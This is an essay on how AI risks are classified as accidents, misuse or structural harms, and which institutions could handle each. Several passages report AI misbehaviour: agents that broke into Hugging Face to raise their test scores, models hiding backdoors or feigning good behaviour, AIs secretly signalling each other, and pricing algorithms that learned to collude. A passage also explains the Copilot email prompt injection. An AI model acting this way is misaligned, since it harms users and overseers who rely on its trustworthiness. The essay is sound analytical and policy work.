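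Several readers replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, pointed out that people call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", sounded more forgiving because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded that the point had merit. Steven Byrnes mentioned the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The presidential commission that investigated it had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

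Rob Bensinger defended the split, saying it only separates disasters that the developers intended from those they did not. If a would-be dictator lost control of an AI, he would count that as an accident, because the dictator's wishes would no longer affect what happens. Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction because newcomers tend to assume that the danger is a bad person with an AI, no matter how often he explains that he means an AI nobody can control.

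The way engineers use the word "accident" supports Shah and Byrnes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, separates accidents from hazards, the conditions that can lead to them. It counts an organisation's habits among the hazards, so someone can call a crash an accident and still look for its cause in how the organisation is run.

But the Boeing case also gives Krueger some support. The crashes killed 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Calling the crashes accidents had not protected the company, but the criminal case relied on a deliberate lie. If Boeing had disclosed everything and the regulator had accepted the danger, prosecutors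 would have had a much weaker case, and that situation is closer to what Krueger had in mind.

Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options, and insisted that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The definition used so far would count a known side effect as an accident if nobody wanted it. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, uses a finer scale from the law. The commenter reserves "accident" for harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee, and places negligence, recklessness and *oblique intent* between accident and intent. Oblique intent means knowing that the harm will follow as a side effect.

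Krueger's cases fall in those middle three. Somebody in the LessWrong discussion proposed the word "recklessness" instead of "accidents", but Bensinger objected that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else.

### Dropping the distinction

In the 2024 talk, Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People who misuse AI agents will increasingly tell them to do something harmful on their own. An agent given that instruction then behaves much like one that chose the harm unprompted, so the two cases differ mainly in how they began.

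Ngo argued that the technical defences against misuse and against misbehaving models also overlap. A laboratory needs much the same equipment to watch its users for abuse as to watch its models. A model with a hidden back door changes its behaviour when it receives a particular input, and a model that has been pretending to be well behaved might do the same. A user who words a request to make a model ignore its rules is doing something similar to an AI that sends another AI a secret message to make it misbehave.

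For governments, Ngo thought it mattered more who was behind the threat. People who picture terrorists making a bioweapon with a freely available model want fewer open models. But states have probably built the worst bioweapons, and a state would have powerful AI even if nobody released a model openly. Someone worried about states might therefore want more open models, to help with defence. Ngo suggested looking for "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. This doesn't require first working out whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

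The technical argument has held up fairly well, since much of CISA's advice on agents used by hackers would also work against an agent that had escaped. But the remedies for misuse are more advanced than those for misalignment. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that society can handle most misuse with measures it already has, such as those against bioterrorism, whereas researchers have worked on misalignment for years and still don't know how to solve it. A government that treated the two as one problem might spend its whole budget on misuse because it understands misuse better.

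Ngo's coalition also doesn't solve the legal problem, because police can arrest only its human members and would still need to find out who gave the orders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better test result, which is hard to describe as a grab for power.

### Counting risks at MIT

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 published frameworks. The 74 include nine that the team added in late 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The team could classify 1,480 of the risks by cause, recording whether each source attributed the risk to a human or an AI, and whether it presented the harm as intentional.

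The sources presented 35% of these risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The team could not place the other 30% in either group, because the source was unclear or the harm could happen both ways. Adding up the team's more detailed figures gives roughly this breakdown:

| Presented cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI | 8% | 20% | 12% |
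| Interaction, or unclear | 2% | 4% | 12% |

(The total is slightly below 100% because the team did not publish its smallest figures.)

Only about 43% of the risks fit either the textbook case of misuse, in which a human intends harm, or the textbook accident, in which an AI does harm unintentionally.

One reviewer coded each risk as its source presented it, so the 30% includes carelessly described risks as well as real hybrids. The figures don't mean that 30% of AI risks are neither accident nor misuse, or that the other 57% have no institution to deal with them. The team also counts a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing some goal. A known side effect, which Krueger would not call misuse, could therefore be coded as intentional, just as a terrorist attack would be.

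The MIT AI Risk Repository counts descriptions of risks, so a risk that ten frameworks mention can count ten times, however unlikely it is. A separate database covers real events, which MIT classifies with the help of language models, according to the repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 of the repository's risk categories. Competition between developers and the centralisation of power were among the five rated most severe, and neither requires a system to malfunction or anyone to commit a crime. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that, without new safeguards, competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The results are averages of personal judgements,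 and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes.

The experts thought AI developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with the risks, while users and the public were most exposed to them. But an institution can be responsible for a risk without having the power to act on it, and for several kinds of harm, each institution has only part of the power it would need.

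### Aims that nobody gave the machine

Pricing software can also do something purposeful that no person intended, though the result is less dramatic than the Hugging Face intrusion. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment in which simple learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, even though nobody had told them to collude and they had no way to communicate. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

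If shops' software did this, customers would overpay much as they do under a cartel. The Justice Department and the FTC would be the obvious agencies to step in. But the main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, and the shops would not have made one. The FTC's wider power over unfair competition might cover the case, though the outcome would be uncertain.

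*Signals in the Noise* (2026), on how outsiders might detect a loss of control, finds the same weakness in AI regulation. Rules that sort systems by risk mostly address foreseeable misuse and safety failures, and responsibility for anything else is scattered across overlapping laws. The paper also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. A law like California's is poorly suited to that, because a regulator may hear nothing until somebody is hurt. The American agencies that wrote the October guidance on uninstructed agents can act sooner, but they cannot make a laboratory follow their advice.

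### Stolen models and hijacked agents

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted a copy online for anyone to download. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the leak had happened. A fraudster's later use of the model would be misuse, but the leak that made it possible was a security failure, and police could not recover the copies.

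In January 2025 the US Commerce Department addressed part of the risk of model theft by restricting exports of the most advanced closed models and setting security conditions for storing them abroad. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The EU requires developers to protect their most powerful models against theft, but an American regulator would have to find another law that applied, such as one on customers' data.

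A hijacked agent causes a similar split. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send someone an email with hidden instructions, and when Copilot later read it while doing other work, it could leak the company's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

If an attacker had exploited the flaw in Copilot, the police would have looked for the sender, and an engineer would have asked why Copilot could not distinguish the text of an email from an instruction. The police have no authority over Copilot's design, and no American regulator has to approve such an assistant before it goes on sale. The October guidance on control incidents also excludes hijacked agents.

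### Dangerous knowledge found in good faith

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to search for new drugs and screen out toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, its researchers reversed the scoring so that the model looked for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be deadlier. The researchers made none of them and described the experiment in a journal in 2022 as a warning. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) cites the case to show how easily a useful system can become a dangerous one.

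The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical weapons but allows research on protection against them. Its inspectors mainly visit factories and stockpiles, and have no routine way to check a list of molecules on a company's computer. American officials could ask the researchers to keep quiet, as the NSA did with the AI companies over cryptography and biosecurity advisers did with the flu papers, but the constitutional protection of free speech would make it difficult to order them to.

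Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment somebody works it out, unless the government releases it. The author's motives do not matter. But this power has limits. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

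### Power used within the law

In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police used in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state had detained large numbers of Muslims. The system behind it flagged people for investigation over ordinary behaviour such as using a lot of electricity or not using their front door. The surveillance was deliberate, so critics abroad could reasonably call it misuse. But the police, prosecutors and courts that would have to act on that description all answer to the ruling Communist Party.

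Better alignment does not reduce the risk of totalitarianism and could increase it. In the argument over Krueger's post, Bensinger described the risk of global totalitarianism as small but not negligible if researchers solve the alignment problem. A dictator needs thousands of officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. A dictator with software that reliably followed orders would need fewer officials.

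Ngo's definition of a misaligned coalition covers only illegitimate attempts to gain power, so it excludes a company that wins by selling the best product. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court likewise distinguished illegal monopolies from those that come from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A laboratory whose models did most of the world's office work could have reached that position without breaking any competition law.

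Kilian describes how governments might contribute. If they are racing one another, they have to buy from the few companies with the leading models, and the more they buy, the more they depend on those companies. A legislature could break the cycle by limiting how much any one company supplies, but its members might hesitate to weaken a supplier their army relies on.

### What structural risk means

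Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk, harm that comes from the situation people are in, with the example of railways. On one account of the First World War, Europe's armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but they gave frightened governments less time to change their minds. (Historians still argue about how much this mattered.)

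AI could create a similar pressure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden submarines and missile launchers easy to find, a country that feared losing its weapons might fire first in a crisis, even though no AI system had launched a weapon.

Pressure can also affect how people build AI. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision. Engineers had turned emergency braking off because they feared that a jumpy car would look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

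Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Replacing one nervous engineer would not have changed Uber's managers or competitors.

The authorities examined both the immediate cause of the crash and the conditions that made it more likely. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. A county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. So an accident investigation can examine incentives, contrary to what Krueger feared, although the NTSB could only recommend changes.

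Kilian sorts structural risks by where the chain of causes begins:

- *Antecedent structural causes*: circumstances push people into a dangerous decision about AI, as when a company releases an untested model to keep up with a competitor.
- *Antecedent AI system causes*: an AI system changes the circumstances, as when recommendation software steers people towards more extreme content and makes politics more divided.
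- *Deleterious feedback loops*: causes and effects keep strengthening each other. Distrust of China led the United States to restrict chip exports, for example, which encouraged China to develop its own chips and gave each country more reason to race.

Kilian traces all of these to trust, power and incentives. He admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because any starting point has earlier causes. A researcher can use the classification to trace how a harm developed, but an official could not use it to decide whom to call. One of Kilian's examples of an AI system cause is someone using a model to design a bioweapon, which the FBI would treat as ordinary misuse.

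### Known dangers and competition

People can get used to a danger until it no longer feels like one. Engineers had seen damage to booster rocket seals on space shuttle flights before *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Because those flights had returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and argues that AI companies face the same pressures however capable their systems become. The paper supports Bensinger's point that people taking serious risks may not feel reckless.

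Competition discourages teams from stopping. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* finishes first, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5. Its score is capability minus safety, or 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.1 scores 0.4, so it wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. The careful team could have beaten it only by lowering its safety level below 0.4. In the model, the danger can increase when more teams compete or when teams know each other's capabilities.

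The model is too simple in assuming that there is one winner and that safety always slows a team down. A safer AI system may be easier to sell. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) objects that the model covers only some of the conditions that make cooperation fail.

Within the model, the obvious solution is for every team to agree on a minimum level of safety. But if rival companies privately agreed to slow down, competition authorities might treat the agreement as illegal, even if it was meant to prevent a disaster. A safety regulator could impose the same minimum on them all. The EU can do this for models sold in Europe, but no American agency has a general power to do so. Companies also notice the gap. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes the complaint that AI development "has outstripped the evolution of governance frameworks".

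Competition between countries is harder to control, because nobody has authority over all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from them. Adversaries could say the same about the United States. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the longer-term effect as a kind of selection, in which countries that adopt powerful technologies survive and expand while those that resist tend to lose influence.

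Countries have sometimes escaped this trap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples are the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002, but the Montreal Protocol has lasted, partly because industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals. It is much less clear what a country could use in place of advanced AI.

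### Harm from many small acts

Suppose that most large employers in a city buy the same software to screen job applications, and that it gives low scores to people with gaps in their careers. A woman who spent five years caring for her father cannot find work anywhere, although each employer has turned away just one applicant who looked unsuitable.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces American workplace discrimination law. It can act if a hiring practice unlawfully disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age, but a career gap is not one of them. The commission also normally looks at one employer at a time, and none of these employers caused the whole problem.

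A lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software, is testing whether the shared supplier can be held responsible. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Workday denies the claims. If Mobley wins, one company will be liable for many small decisions, but only where the discrimination is already illegal.

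Environmental damage builds up in much the same way. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, warns that AI can spread wasteful practices across many industries at once, especially when their applications rely on the same few models. The damage may be irreversible and hard to trace. An environmental agency can limit one power station's emissions, but it has no authority over the thousands of firms whose use of AI keeps the station running.

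### Whether the category is too vague

The scope of a regulator's mandate has to be defined, and even people who like the idea of "structural risk" see that it can cover almost anything. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends treating structural risk as a way of looking at any risk, because accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, although Krueger has said that the large majority is. In a later comment on the post, one of its writers said it was unnecessary and confusing to sort risks by whether incompetence, malice or incentives were mostly to blame.

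*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* links misuse to specific tasks, such as testing systems against attack, limiting their permissions and reporting incidents. Its indicators for "social cognition and structural risks" are boundaries of responsibility, public participation and capacity building, which are worthwhile but too vague for an inspector to enforce. American regulators face a further difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance.

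The usual reply is that financial and environmental regulators already deal with harms that have no single culprit. After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators began scoring the largest banks on their size, complexity, international business, links to other banks and how hard they would be to replace. A bank with a higher score must hold more capital to absorb losses, even if it has done nothing wrong.

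Congress also created a council of financial regulators in 2010 that can place other companies under stricter supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. In 2014 the council placed the insurer MetLife under this supervision, and MetLife sued. A judge overturned the decision in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble. By late 2018 no company outside banking was still under this kind of supervision. The banks' scores have lasted, but the council's experience shows that a broad mandate can remain law and still be difficult to use.

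Water pollution is a closer match for harm from many small acts. Under the Clean Water Act, officials work out how much of a pollutant a river or bay can take, then divide that amount among the sources. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency did this for Chesapeake Bay, which collects water from six states and Washington, D.C. The states still missed important targets for 2025, partly because the law gave the agency a total to enforce but little direct power over the fertiliser and manure that wash off farms.

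These regulators do not need a theory of structural risk, because each has something to measure. A regulator could also find something to measure for some AI harms. For example, it could count how many hospitals or banks rely on the same model and require backups above a certain share. *From AGI to ASI* notes that research on AI in finance already gives supervisors reasons for tighter limits, since learning systems that act alike could spread one bank's losses to all the others. The pressure one laboratory puts on another, or a government's dependence on its supplier, is much harder to measure.

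Another answer is to worry less about finding one body to take charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can restore them whether a criminal, a hijacked assistant or a stray agent deleted them. But backups would not help someone whom the police had singled out for avoiding the front door.
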